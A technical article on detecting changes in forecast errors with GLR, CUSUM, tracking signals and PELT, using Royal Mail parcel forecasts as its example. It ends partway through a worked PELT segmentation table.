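# Detecting changes in forecast errors: PELT, FOCuS and OCD compared

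## Forecast errors, losses and what it means to detect a change

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that finds when a data series starts to behave differently. Forecasters can use it to check their models. A model fitted to past data forecasts accurately only while the process behind those data stays much the same. Once the process changes, the forecasts may become biased or unreliable, and this shows in the errors. PELT, one of the standard methods, divides a complete record into segments. FOCuS and OCD check for a change each time a new observation arrives, FOCuS in one stream of data and OCD in many at once.

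Every day Royal Mail, the British postal operator, forecasts how many parcels each of its delivery offices will handle, and managers use the forecast to staff their shifts. Volumes rise around Christmas, but the date of the rise differs between years and offices. In *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025) ran a detector on one office's forecast errors, which put the start of the 2020 peak at 2 December. The date may well keep moving, since Royal Mail predicted a record Black Friday period for 2026 as shoppers bought earlier (Post & Parcel, *Royal Mail: We've been planning for Christmas since January*, 2026).

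If the alarm comes late, the office is short of staff while parcels pile up. If it comes when nothing has changed, managers call in staff they don't need, or analysts rebuild a model that was working. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) lists computing, analysts' time, validation and less stable forecasts among the drawbacks of rebuilding. A detector that reacts quickly to small changes also reacts to noise, so reducing false alarms tends to delay detection. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) treats this trade-off as central to the problem.

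### Errors, losses and the baseline

A forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast made for it, usually one step ahead. If an office forecasts 4,000 parcels and 4,620 arrive, the error is +620. A loss is a number that measures how bad the forecast was, such as the squared or absolute error. Most losses drop the sign, so a loss series can show that forecasts have got worse but not whether they are too high or too low.

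Whether an error of +620 parcels is alarming depends on the baseline, meaning the mean and variance of the errors before any change. Forecasters estimate the baseline from a training period that they assume contains no changes. Grundy and colleagues used July to October, because the Christmas peak can start any time from the beginning of November. Suppose the training errors average 20 parcels, with a standard deviation of 200. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the error of 620 into a standardised error of 3. The baseline mean need not be zero, so a model with a small constant bias can still be used. The detector then looks for departures from that bias.

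Changes in the mean and the variance of the errors both matter here. A shift in the mean is bias. If the office starts to receive more parcels than forecast on most days, the errors centre on a positive number. A change in the variance can leave the forecasts right on average but make the prediction interval, the range that should contain the next value with a stated probability, too narrow or too wide. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast contains 95% of normally distributed values. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles and the interval stays the same, it contains only about 67%. If the standard deviation halves, nearly every value falls inside, and the manager is paying for a safety margin that the office no longer needs.

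Squared errors respond to changes in both the mean and the variance. Grundy and colleagues show that the average squared error, measured around the baseline mean, rises by the change in variance plus the square of the shift in mean. For standardised errors, a mean shift of one standard deviation raises the average from 1 to 2, and so does doubling the variance. An analyst who monitors only the squared errors can detect a change but cannot tell whether it was in the mean or the variance.

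### Changepoints, offline and online

A changepoint is the time of the last observation before the data's distribution changes. *gridcp* (2026), a paper on a Python package for online detection, describes this as the usual statistical definition. Yu and colleagues instead use the first observation after the change. This one-step difference matters when comparing short detection delays.

Offline methods look for changes in a complete, stored record. Online methods decide after each new observation whether to raise an alarm. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, give two reasons against rerunning an offline method every day instead. Each rerun is another test on mostly the same data, so the chance of a false alarm grows in a way that is hard to account for, and storage and running time grow with the record. They call an algorithm online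 only if the computation and memory needed for a new observation do not depend on how many came before, which is stricter than the everyday definition.

### The GLR statistic

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) statistic measures how much better the data fit a model with one change than a model with none. Take standardised errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and suppose that they are independent and normal with variance one. Without a change, their mean is zero throughout. The alternative is that the mean moved to some value $d$ after observation $s$. For a single error $e$, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities is

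$$2\left(\frac{e^2}{2}-\frac{(e-d)^2}{2}\right)=2de-d^2.$$

An error near $d$ adds to the evidence for a change, and an error near zero subtracts from it. Write $S$ for the sum of the errors after observation $s$ and $m=n-s$ for their number. The terms then add up to $2dS-md^2$. Nobody knows $d$ in advance, so the method uses the value that makes this expression largest, which is the average error $S/m$. Substituting it leaves $S^2/m$. The time of the change is unknown too, and the last step takes the largest result over every possible starting point:

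$$G_n=\max_{0\le s<n}\frac{(e_{s+1}+\dots+e_n)^2}{n-s}.$$

This is the square of the sum of the errors since the supposed change, divided by their number. The division makes short and long stretches comparable, because without a change $S^2/m$ averages one at any length. The detector raises an alarm when $G_n$ first reaches a threshold. Siegmund and Venkatraman (1995), in *Using the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistic for Sequential Detection of a Change-Point*, worked out approximate run lengths for this case of a normal mean with known variance.

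Many authors leave out the factor of two. Basseville and Nikiforov's *Change Detection Algorithms* (1993) gives the same formula with a half in front, so a threshold on that scale must be doubled before it is compared with $G_n$.

This example uses six standardised errors: 0, 1, 0, 5, 4, 5. The series is short and the shift is far larger than most real ones, so the arithmetic is easy to do by hand. After the sixth error, there are six possible starting points for the shift.

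| Change supposed after observation | Errors since then | Sum | Sum squared ÷ number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, 5, 4, 5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 5, 4, 5 | 15 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25.0 |

The largest value, 65.3, occurs with the changepoint at observation 3, which is also where a reader would place it by eye. Repeating the calculation after each new error gives 0, 1, 0.5, 25, 40.5 and 65.3. With a threshold of 31, the alarm comes at the fifth observation, two observations after the change.

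### Page's recursion and the older tracking signals

Each new observation adds a starting point to check, so computing $G_n$ directly gets slower as the record grows. The statistician E. S. Page had published a much cheaper statistic in 1954, for a forecaster willing to name the size of the shift $d$ beforehand:

$$Q_n=\max\{0,\;Q_{n-1}+2de_n-d^2\},\qquad Q_0=0.$$

This statistic is an early example of a CUSUM, which is built from cumulative sums of deviations from the baseline. Updating it requires keeping only one number in memory. A positive $d$ detects only upward shifts, so a second copy with $-d$ is needed to detect downward ones.

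The weakness of Page's method is the choice of $d$. If the true shift is $\delta$, each observation after the change adds $d(2\delta-d)$ on average, which is negative whenever $\delta$ is less than half of $d$. The statistic then keeps falling back to zero although the forecasts are biased. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FOCuS, also notes that Page's method has almost no power against changes smaller than half the assumed size. Choosing $d$ too small does less harm but can still delay detection. On the six errors above, $d=1$ gives 0, 1, 0, 9, 16 and 25, which is still short of 31 when the GLR statistic has already passed it. The maximum of $Q_n$ over all values of $d$ is exactly $G_n$, which FOCuS computes efficiently.

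Forecasters already monitored their errors with tracking signals before they borrowed these methods. A tracking signal divides a running total or running average of the signed errors by a running average of their absolute size, and the forecaster investigates when the ratio passes a control limit. R. G. Brown's 1963 version uses the total, and D. W. Trigg's 1964 version uses an exponentially smoothed average. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, compared the two on 1,000 simulated series, with limits that gave about 100 periods between false alarms. With both smoothing constants at 0.1, Brown's total took 18.1 periods on average to flag a step of half a standard deviation, against 56.9 for the smoothed signal. At three standard deviations the smoothed signal was slightly faster, at 2.7 periods against 3.6. Gardner's explanation for the smoothed signal's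 delays is that smoothing often pulls it back inside its limits before it can raise an alarm.

*Dominant tracking signals* (1988), however, proposed other performance criteria and found the smoothed signal substantially better. It also found that the control limits published at the time could produce false alarm rates far from their stated ones, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons that use published limits without checking them. Katz later tested a tracking signal on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using it to decide when to choose a new model. It did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of model searches. Changing the model made little difference on average for those series, so even a perfect signal could not have helped much.

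### How long detection takes

Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A rough estimate follows directly from the GLR formula. After a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the sum of $m$ errors is about $md$, and squaring it and dividing by $m$ gives $md^2$. The evidence therefore grows by about $d^2$ per observation, and

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\text{threshold}}{d^2}.$$

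With a threshold of 31, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 31 observations to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 124. For daily forecasts, that is about one month and four months respectively. Detecting a change within a week requires a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. The six-error series also fits this rule. Its last three errors average 4.67, so the evidence grows by about 21.8 per observation and passes 31 at the second of these errors.

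This is an average, and it is accurate only when the threshold is high enough for the noise to even out. *Change Detection Algorithms* gives the general form, where the expected delay is the threshold divided by the Kullback information, which measures how much the distributions before and after the change differ. For a mean shift that information is $d^2/2$ on the undoubled scale, so the two versions agree.

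Papers also differ in how they summarise detection delay. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) averages the delay only over runs with no false alarm before the change. Chen and colleagues also define a worst-case delay, over every possible time of change and every possible history before it. History matters because a statistic that is already high when the change occurs needs a smaller increase to reach the threshold. For Page's recursion, the worst case is a statistic of zero when the change occurs.

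### Counting false alarms

The average run length, which Chen and colleagues call patience, is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. It is an average and does not guarantee that a false alarm will take that long to occur. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, gives the example of independent tests that each raise an alarm with probability $1/\gamma$, which makes the average wait $\gamma$. With one test a day and $\gamma$ = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is 31% within the first year and 63% within the first 1,000 days.

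A forecaster who cares about one season may prefer to limit the probability of at least one false alarm over a fixed horizon, such as the next 90 days. In the same example that probability is about 9%. The strictest criterion limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The independent tests fail this criterion, because one of them is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if monitoring continues.

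Making false alarms rarer adds little delay when the shift is large. Yu and colleagues cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that, for long run lengths, the best achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length divided by the Kullback information. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds about 4.6 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 18 for a shift of half that size. Romano and colleagues point out that a constant threshold is enough to control the average run length, but limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm requires a threshold that rises as observations accumulate.

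## Choosing which error series to monitor

The formula for detection delay divides the threshold by $d^2$, where $d$ is the shift in the monitored series. That shift can be much smaller than the change in the process, so monitoring the wrong series can delay an alarm by months. Some forecasting models adjust to a new level within a few steps, so their errors soon return to normal. Squaring the errors, or recording only whether each value fell inside its prediction interval, also weakens the evidence of a bias.

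### Why errors and not the raw data

Parcel volumes vary with the weekday and the season, and one busy day tends to follow another. A detector designed for independent values around a constant mean would raise alarms at these ordinary patterns. The alternative is to fit a complete model to the data before and after each possible changepoint and compare the fits. Grundy and colleagues object that the model for the period after the change needs at least as many observations as it has parameters, which means at least a full year of data if there is yearly seasonality. Fitting also takes longer as the record grows, and it is hard to choose a threshold that gives a known rate of false alarms.

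A forecasting model has already removed most of the structure in the data, so its errors should look like noise until something changes. The detector needs only these errors, so the same approach works for forecasts from a neural network or an experienced manager. Royal Mail, for example, supplied its errors without the parcel counts or the forecasts.

Aue, Dienes and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series*, also give a statistical reason to monitor residuals. They use residuals from autoregressive moving average (ARMA) models, which predict each value from recent values and recent errors. Monitoring autocorrelated raw data requires estimating its long-run variance, which accounts for the dependence between neighbouring values and is notoriously hard to estimate well. Monitoring residuals makes this estimate unnecessary.

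The errors should come from real forecasts, each issued before its outcome, not from the model's fit to its training data. Katz also measured evidence against the deployed model using in-sample information criteria, which score the fit to past data and penalize complexity. This measure did not predict when the forecasts would get worse.

### How much of a shift reaches the errors

Let $d$ be the shift in the mean of the process and $\Delta$ the shift in the mean of the forecast errors, both measured in standard deviations of the errors before the change. The detection delay depends on $\Delta$, not on $d$.

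Grundy and colleagues assume that the forecaster's average error is a constant $b$ before the change and a different constant, $b+\Delta$, after it. The errors then follow the simple model that detectors are designed for, with noise around one level and then noise around another. A forecasting model that does badly every August breaks the first assumption. One that fully adjusts to the new level breaks the second, but Grundy and colleagues argue that nobody would want an alarm in that case, because the forecasts are still good.

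An autoregressive model of order one, or AR(1), satisfies both assumptions from the second step after a change. Suppose the process has mean $\mu$ and the model's coefficient is 0.8. If the latest value is $y$, the next forecast is $\mu+0.8(y-\mu)$. When the mean rises to $\mu+d$, the first error after the change contains the whole shift, because the forecast used a value from before it. From the second step on, the latest value averages $\mu+d$, so the forecast averages $\mu+0.8d$. The outcome averages $\mu+d$, so the errors average only $0.2d$.

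For a shift of one standard deviation, each later error adds 0.04 to the evidence. With a threshold of 31, detection then takes about 770 observations, or more than two years of daily forecasts, compared with 31 observations if the whole shift had reached the errors.

The raw data would not reveal this shift much sooner. Values with an autocorrelation of 0.8 often stay above their mean for long stretches even when nothing has changed. The average of $m$ such values has a variance of about $25/m$, compared with $1/m$ for independent noise, so an analyst who allows for the dependence also gains about 0.04 per observation. Only the first step after the shift gives a clear jump, and a detector that assumes a constant shift makes little use of it. AR(p)-FOCuS is a variant of FOCuS for autocorrelated series.

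Aue and colleagues' general formula for an ARMA model is

$$\Delta=d\,\frac{1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p}{1+\theta_1+\dots+\theta_q},$$

where the $\phi$ coefficients apply to past values and the $\theta$ coefficients to past errors. Positive $\phi$ coefficients shrink the shift and negative ones enlarge it. With $\phi=-0.8$ and $\theta=0.2$, the errors shift by 1.5 times as much as the data.

### Forecasters that adapt

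Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it after each error. If $f_t$ is the forecast for time $t$ and $e_t$ its error, the next forecast is

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+ae_t,$$

where $a$ is a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. The next error is $y_{t+1}-f_t-ae_t$. Since $f_t$ equals $y_t-e_t$, this becomes

$$e_{t+1}=(1-a)e_t+(y_{t+1}-y_t).$$

Once the process has settled at its new mean, $y_{t+1}-y_t$ averages zero, so the mean error shrinks by a factor of $1-a$ at every step. It starts at $d$, so it is $d(1-a)^{s-1}$ at step $s$.

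Grundy and colleagues also find that the mean error decays to zero, but the formula in their preprint has a minus sign where this recursion gives a plus. The printed formula gives a nonzero mean error even when $d$ is zero.

The total evidence is the sum of the squared mean errors over all the steps:

$$d^2\left(1+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^4+\dots\right)=\frac{d^2}{a(2-a)}.$$

For $d=1$ and $a=0.3$ this is 1.96, however long monitoring continues. No usable threshold is that low, because even without a change, a single standardised error pushes the GLR statistic past 2 about one time in six.

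Reaching even 1.96 would require a detector designed for this exact pattern of decay. The GLR statistic assumes a constant shift, so the decaying shift contributes at most 1.6 to it, at the fourth observation. The next table shows how this depends on the smoothing parameter. The last column is the smallest shift, in standard deviations, whose average contribution reaches a threshold of 31.

| Smoothing parameter $a$ | Mean error at step 10, for $d=1$ | Total evidence, for $d=1$ | Largest contribution to the GLR statistic, for $d=1$ | Smallest shift that reaches 31 |
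|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Missing such a shift often does little harm. The sum of squared mean errors is also the extra squared error that the shift causes, so with $a=0.3$ a shift of one standard deviation adds about as much squared error as two ordinary days of forecasting. By the time anyone could respond, the model has adjusted to the shift. Katz proposes rebuilding a model only if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of rebuilding, and here rebuilding would avoid almost no loss.

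Some missed shifts do more harm. If an office sets its rosters seven days ahead, the first seven forecasts after a jump all miss by the full $d$, because the office made them before the jump. A steady drift also does harm, because the model never catches up. If the process rises by $\beta$ at every step, the mean error settles at $\beta/a$. With $a=0.1$ and a drift of 0.05 standard deviations a day, the forecasts end up half a standard deviation too low. A detector can find this bias because it is constant, but at a threshold of 31 that takes about four months, plus the time the bias takes to build up.

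Missing a change can be harmful for forecasters such as central banks. In the Bank of England working paper *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual tests put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they often miss breakdowns in short records. Their procedure sets the false alarm rate by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a break that goes undetected for too long.

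### Signed or squared errors

Signed errors are the best series for finding a bias, because errors in the same direction add up while random ones tend to cancel. Castle, Doornik and Hendry conclude in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2025) that a run of growing one-step errors with the same sign most likely comes from a sudden shift. Their example is UK inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022 while the Bank of England made large forecast errors. Business software also uses the sign. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a tracking signal like Brown's, based on the total of the signed errors.

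Squared errors are the natural series for finding a change in variance. Suppose that the errors have variance 1 before the change and $r$ after it. For a single error $e$, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is

$$e^2\left(1-\frac1r\right)-\log r.$$

After the change, $e^2$ averages $r$, so the evidence grows by an average of $r-1-\log r$ per observation, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A version of FOCuS for changes in variance uses the same likelihood.

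A bias also raises the average squared error, so a detector that uses only squared errors treats a bias of $\Delta$ as a variance of $r=1+\Delta^2$. For a bias of one standard deviation, the squared errors give 0.31 units of evidence per observation and the signed errors give 1, so detection from the squared errors takes about three times as long. The table gives approximate delays in observations at a threshold of 31.

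| Change in the errors | Signed errors | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.5 standard deviations | 124 | 1,154 |
| Bias of 1 standard deviation | 31 | 101 |
| Bias of 2 standard deviations | 8 | 13 |
| Standard deviation doubles | no steady growth | 19 |
| Standard deviation halves | no steady growth | 49 |

Squared errors are at the greatest disadvantage when the bias is small, because the evidence is then about $\Delta^4/2$ instead of $\Delta^2$. Aue and colleagues prove a matching result for their detectors, in which the drift in the squared residuals is the square of the drift in the residuals. Monitoring squared errors can also miss a bias completely. If the mean shifts by 0.8 standard deviations while the variance falls from 1 to 0.36, the average squared error is $0.64+0.36=1$, the same as before.

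Signed errors can trigger an alarm when their variance changes, even if the forecasts are not biased. If the standard deviation doubles, the GLR statistic becomes four times as large on average, so a threshold of 31 works like one of about 8 and an alarm comes quickly even though the mean has not moved. An analyst should therefore look at both series before deciding what has changed.

The manual for *cptForecast*, the main function in an R package accompanying the work of Grundy and colleagues, recommends signed errors for detecting changes in the mean and squared errors for changes in the variance. By default the function monitors both. The code in *R/cptForecast.R* gives each detector the user's full false alarm probability, so a setting of 5% allows a combined probability of nearly 10%. A setting of about 2.5% keeps the combined probability to about 5%.

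### The squared-error detector and a missing square

Grundy and colleagues use a variant of Page's CUSUM that compares new errors with a training period. Let $M$ be the number of training errors, $\hat b$ their average and $k$ the number of errors since monitoring began. For squared errors the cumulative sum is

$$Q_k=\sum_{t=M+1}^{M+k}(e_t-\hat b)^2-\frac kM\sum_{t=1}^{M}(e_t-\hat b)^2.$$

The right-hand sum, scaled by $k/M$, is what the squares would add up to if nothing had changed. The detector raises an alarm when the largest gap between $Q_k$ and any earlier value of $Q$ passes a boundary that rises as monitoring continues. For signed errors, $e_t$ replaces the squared terms in both sums.

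Their preprint omits the square in the right-hand sum. This must be a misprint, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Without the square, the whole term would vanish, $Q_k$ would grow by about one baseline variance with every observation, and a false alarm would be certain. Aue and colleagues, whose method this one extends, square the terms in both sums. In the R code, *R/cptForecast.R* also squares the centred errors and passes them to the routine in *R/cptSeqCUSUM.R*, which subtracts their training average. Implementations should use the formula above.

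### How well it works in experiments

Grundy and colleagues simulated an ARMA process with coefficients of $-0.8$ and $0.2$, using 300 observations for training. The mean shifted 100 observations after monitoring began. These coefficients enlarge the shift in the errors, and the signed-error detector raised an alarm 19 observations after it. Another demonstration used an exponential smoothing model with a trend, on data whose variance increased at the same point. Many of the later values fell outside the prediction interval, and the squared-error detector raised an alarm after 7 observations. An adaptive model can therefore correct its own bias and still need monitoring, because its intervals can become too narrow.

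The main simulations ran each scenario 1,000 times. The forecasting models were trained on 300 observations, and the thresholds were set for a 5% probability of ever raising a false alarm. The simulations compared detectors on the errors of an ARMA model, the errors of an exponential smoothing model, and the raw data. All the data were seasonal. Software chose the order of the ARMA model, so the model was not always the correct one.

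When the mean of monthly data shifted by 0.5 to 2.5 noise standard deviations, the detector monitoring ARMA forecast errors found the shift sooner than the one monitoring raw data. When a trend appeared in daily data, both detectors nearly always found it, but the one monitoring ARMA errors did so sooner at every slope tested.

The remaining scenarios changed the autoregressive coefficient, which determines how strongly each value depends on the one before. Monitoring errors again worked better than monitoring raw data. All three detectors did better when the dependence became stronger. The error variance explains why. If the true coefficient moves from $\phi_0$ to $\phi_1$ and the noise has variance 1, the variance of the errors becomes

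$$1+\frac{(\phi_1-\phi_0)^2}{1-\phi_1^2}.$$

If a forecast keeps using the old AR(1) coefficient, a rise in the true coefficient from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the variance of the one-step errors by about 3.6, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.5. The evidence per observation is 1.3 for the rise and 0.09 for the fall.

These results favour monitoring errors partly because of the study's design. Grundy and colleagues did not remove the seasonal pattern from the raw data. In the quarterly scenarios the seasonal averages were $-2$, 5, 7 and $-10$, which have a variance of 44.5, compared with 1 to 3 for the noise before the change. They acknowledge that the seasonal pattern inflates the variance estimate for the raw-data detector and makes changes harder to find. Subtracting the seasonal averages first would have made the comparison stronger. In the scenario with a shifted mean,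 the ARMA coefficients also enlarge the shift in the errors by a factor of almost 1.9. Positive autocorrelation, as in the AR(1) example, would have shrunk it.

They also describe false alarm rates below 7.5% as conservative, but these rates cover only the 100 observations before the change, while the 5% setting was meant to apply to unlimited monitoring. The average delays exclude runs without an alarm, so a detector that often misses a change can look faster than it is.

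Grundy and colleagues tested the method on two real series. In the Royal Mail series, the detectors on the signed and squared errors both raised an alarm on 2 December, when the mean and variance had both risen. There is no independent date for the start of the Christmas peak, so this example cannot show how long detection took.

The other series was the monthly share of accident and emergency admissions in English hospitals related to gallstones. An earlier retrospective study of the full record from 2010 to 2020 had found a changepoint in its trend. Grundy and colleagues fitted a seasonal model to the data up to 2013, used the errors from 2013 to 2016 for training, and then monitored the rest as if it were arriving month by month. The signed detector raised an alarm four months after the changepoint and the squared detector after two. They estimate that a method that refits the whole seasonal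 model would need at least 24 months, but this minimum would not apply to a method that kept the seasonal pattern fixed and looked only for a new trend. The squared detector does not usually detect a change in trend first, and one series with 36 training errors is not enough to tell whether it did so here by chance.

### Absolute loss, pinball loss and interval misses

Some organisations record only a loss, or forecast a range or a quantile instead of a single number. The resulting series can also be useful, but most contain less information about a change.

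Absolute errors have the same weakness as squared errors, since they also drop the sign. A bias of one standard deviation raises their average from 0.80 to 1.17. They are less sensitive to outliers, because an error of five standard deviations adds 5 to a sum of absolute errors but 25 to a sum of squares.

Pinball loss scores forecasts of a quantile, the level that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For a forecast of the 90% quantile, each parcel above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss and each parcel below it adds 0.1. An office might use such a forecast to have enough staff on nine days out of ten. If volumes rise by half a standard deviation, the office is short of staff on 22% of days instead of 10%, but the average pinball loss rises by only 15%, because the correct quantile minimises the average loss and small errors near a minimum change it very little. Pinball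 loss is a good measure of how serious the errors are, but counting the days above the forecast shows more directly that the quantile is wrong.

Such counts are yes/no data. A 95% interval should miss 5% of the time, so the analyst records a 1 for each miss and a 0 otherwise, and the detector looks for a change in the proportion of ones. If the probability of a miss moves from $p_0$ to $p$, the evidence per observation is

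$$2\left[p\log\frac p{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

When the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the share of observations outside a 95% interval rises from 5% to 33%. At a threshold of 31, monitoring these misses detects the change after about 41 observations, compared with 19 for squared errors. A bias of one standard deviation takes about 161 observations to detect from misses, compared with 31 from signed errors. Counting misses above and below the interval separately reduces the 161 to about 82, because it restores some information about direction. Interval misses are most useful when only the intervals are available, or when extreme errors would dominate a sum of squares.

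Banks and regulators have a similar problem with forecasts of extreme losses. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) monitors forecasts of CoVaR, a measure of how large losses could become when another part of the financial system is in distress. It tests the forecasts every trading day on a fixed-length rolling window and controls the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

If the model forecasts a probability distribution, the analyst can record the probability it gave to values at or below the actual outcome. When the forecasts are well calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, a method for checking calibration continuously. In one test, where the disturbance grew stronger in three phases, its estimate of the change time was closer to the start of the strongest phase than to the start of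 the first in 9,629 of 10,000 runs. An analyst who uses an estimated date to decide which data to discard should check whether a weaker change began earlier.

### Comparing two forecasters

Another option is to run two forecasting models side by side and monitor the difference between their losses. A snowstorm that disrupts deliveries makes both models wrong on the same day, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels much of the shared increase. Comparing the difference with its average over the training period shows whether the current model is losing its advantage over the alternative.

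This series does not show errors that both models share. If both miss the start of the Christmas peak by similar amounts, the difference stays near its baseline even though both sets of forecasts are poor. The signed errors of the current model would show the bias, so the difference works best as an additional series. It also helps in deciding whether to switch models, because a rise in the difference means that a better model is already available.

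Katz tested a trigger of this kind on the M4 monthly series. It compared the deployed model's score on recent data with those of twelve candidate models and started a new model search when the gap was large enough. The benchmark was a fixed schedule with the same cap on searches. When the trigger deployed the candidate with the best recent score, it was less accurate than the schedule at the three-month horizon but 0.4% more accurate at 18 months. When it chose the new model with an information criterion instead, it beat the schedule at all five horizons. Katz concludes that the gap in scores was a useful signal of when to search, but that recent scores were a less reliable guide to which model to use next.

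## Segmenting past errors with PELT

Online detectors compare new errors with a baseline, so the forecaster first needs a stretch of past errors in which nothing changed. Suppose the mean error rose by one standard deviation halfway through the training period and nobody noticed. The baseline mean would lie midway between the old and new levels, and the shift would raise the baseline variance from 1 to 1.25. New errors would then average about 0.45 baseline standard deviations above the baseline mean. At a threshold of 31, the detector would raise an alarm after about 155 observations, even though nothing had changed since monitoring began.

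Searching the stored errors for earlier changes reduces this risk. It also gives the forecaster dates for a backtest, which replays old errors through an online detector to measure how quickly it would have detected those changes. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) is an offline method for this search. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012) introduced it in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*.

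### The penalised cost

Changepoints $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_k$ divide a record of $n$ errors into $k+1$ segments. Each segment has a cost $C$, usually minus twice its maximised log-likelihood, which is low when one distribution fits all its errors well. Splitting a segment never raises this cost, because both halves could keep the parameters of the whole. Minimising the cost alone would therefore favour as many segments as possible. PELT adds a penalty $\beta$ for every changepoint and minimises

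$$\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}C(e_{\tau_{i-1}+1},\dots,e_{\tau_i})+\beta k,\qquad \tau_0=0,\;\tau_{k+1}=n.$$

An extra changepoint is worth adding only if it lowers the cost by more than $\beta$.

The cost function determines which changes PELT can find. For normally distributed errors, a segment of $m$ errors with average $\bar e$ has the following costs, leaving out constants that are the same for every segmentation.

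| Change sought | Cost of a segment | Shortest usable segment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with known variance $\sigma^2$ | $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum(e_t-\bar e)^2$ | 1 |
| Variance, with known mean $\mu$ | $m\log\left(\frac1m\sum(e_t-\mu)^2\right)$ | 2 |
| Mean and variance | $m\log\left(\frac1m\sum(e_t-\bar e)^2\right)$ | 2 |

A program that stores running totals of the errors and their squares can compute any of these costs quickly, however long the segment. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) uses half the first cost, so a penalty from that paper must be doubled to match the first cost as defined here. The costs with a logarithm fail if all the errors in a segment are identical, because the variance is then zero and the cost is minus infinity. Rounding can easily produce two equal errors in a row, so a minimum segment length of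 two is too short in practice.

### The recursion and the pruning rule

A year of daily errors has more than $10^{109}$ possible segmentations. Optimal partitioning, the older algorithm that PELT speeds up, avoids checking them one by one by considering only where the last changepoint could be. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $t$ errors. If the last changepoint is at $s$, the errors up to $s$ must have their own best segmentation, since any better one would lower the total. Therefore

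$$F(t)=\min_{0\le s<t}\{F(s)+C(e_{s+1},\dots,e_t)+\beta\},\qquad F(0)=-\beta.$$

The starting value cancels the penalty on the first segment, which does not follow a changepoint. Some papers use $F(0)=0$ instead, which adds $\beta$ to every total but gives the same segmentation. The algorithm stores the best $s$ for each $t$, then traces the changepoints back from the end of the record. It checks $t$ candidates at step $t$, so the whole record takes $n(n+1)/2$ cost calculations.

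PELT reaches the same answer with fewer calculations. After finding $F(t)$, it permanently discards every candidate $s$ for which

$$F(s)+C(e_{s+1},\dots,e_t)\ge F(t).$$

Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026) write out the short proof in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*. For any later time $T$, splitting the errors from $s+1$ to $T$ at $t$ cannot raise their cost, which gives the first inequality below. The pruning condition gives the second.

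$$\begin{aligned}F(s)+C(e_{s+1},\dots,e_T)+\beta&\ge F(s)+C(e_{s+1},\dots,e_t)+C(e_{t+1},\dots,e_T)+\beta\\&\ge F(t)+C(e_{t+1},\dots,e_T)+\beta.\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the total with the final changepoint at $t$. So at every later time, $t$ is at least as good a final changepoint as $s$, and discarding $s$ cannot make the result worse.

Some cost functions include a term that depends on the segment's length, so splitting a segment can raise the cost. For these, Killick and colleagues add a negative constant to the left side of the pruning condition, which makes pruning less frequent. A minimum segment length also delays pruning. If the minimum is seven errors, $t$ cannot be the last changepoint until seven errors have followed it, so the program has to keep $s$ until then.

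### The six errors again

The six standardised errors from the GLR example were 0, 1, 0, 5, 4 and 5. With the cost for a change in mean, a variance of one and a penalty of $2\log 6=3.58$, PELT segments them as follows.

| $t$ | Error | Candidates for the last changepoint | $F(t)$ | Best candidate | Discarded after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
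| 3 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.25 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 4 | 4.75 | 3 | none |
| 6 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.92 | 3 | none |

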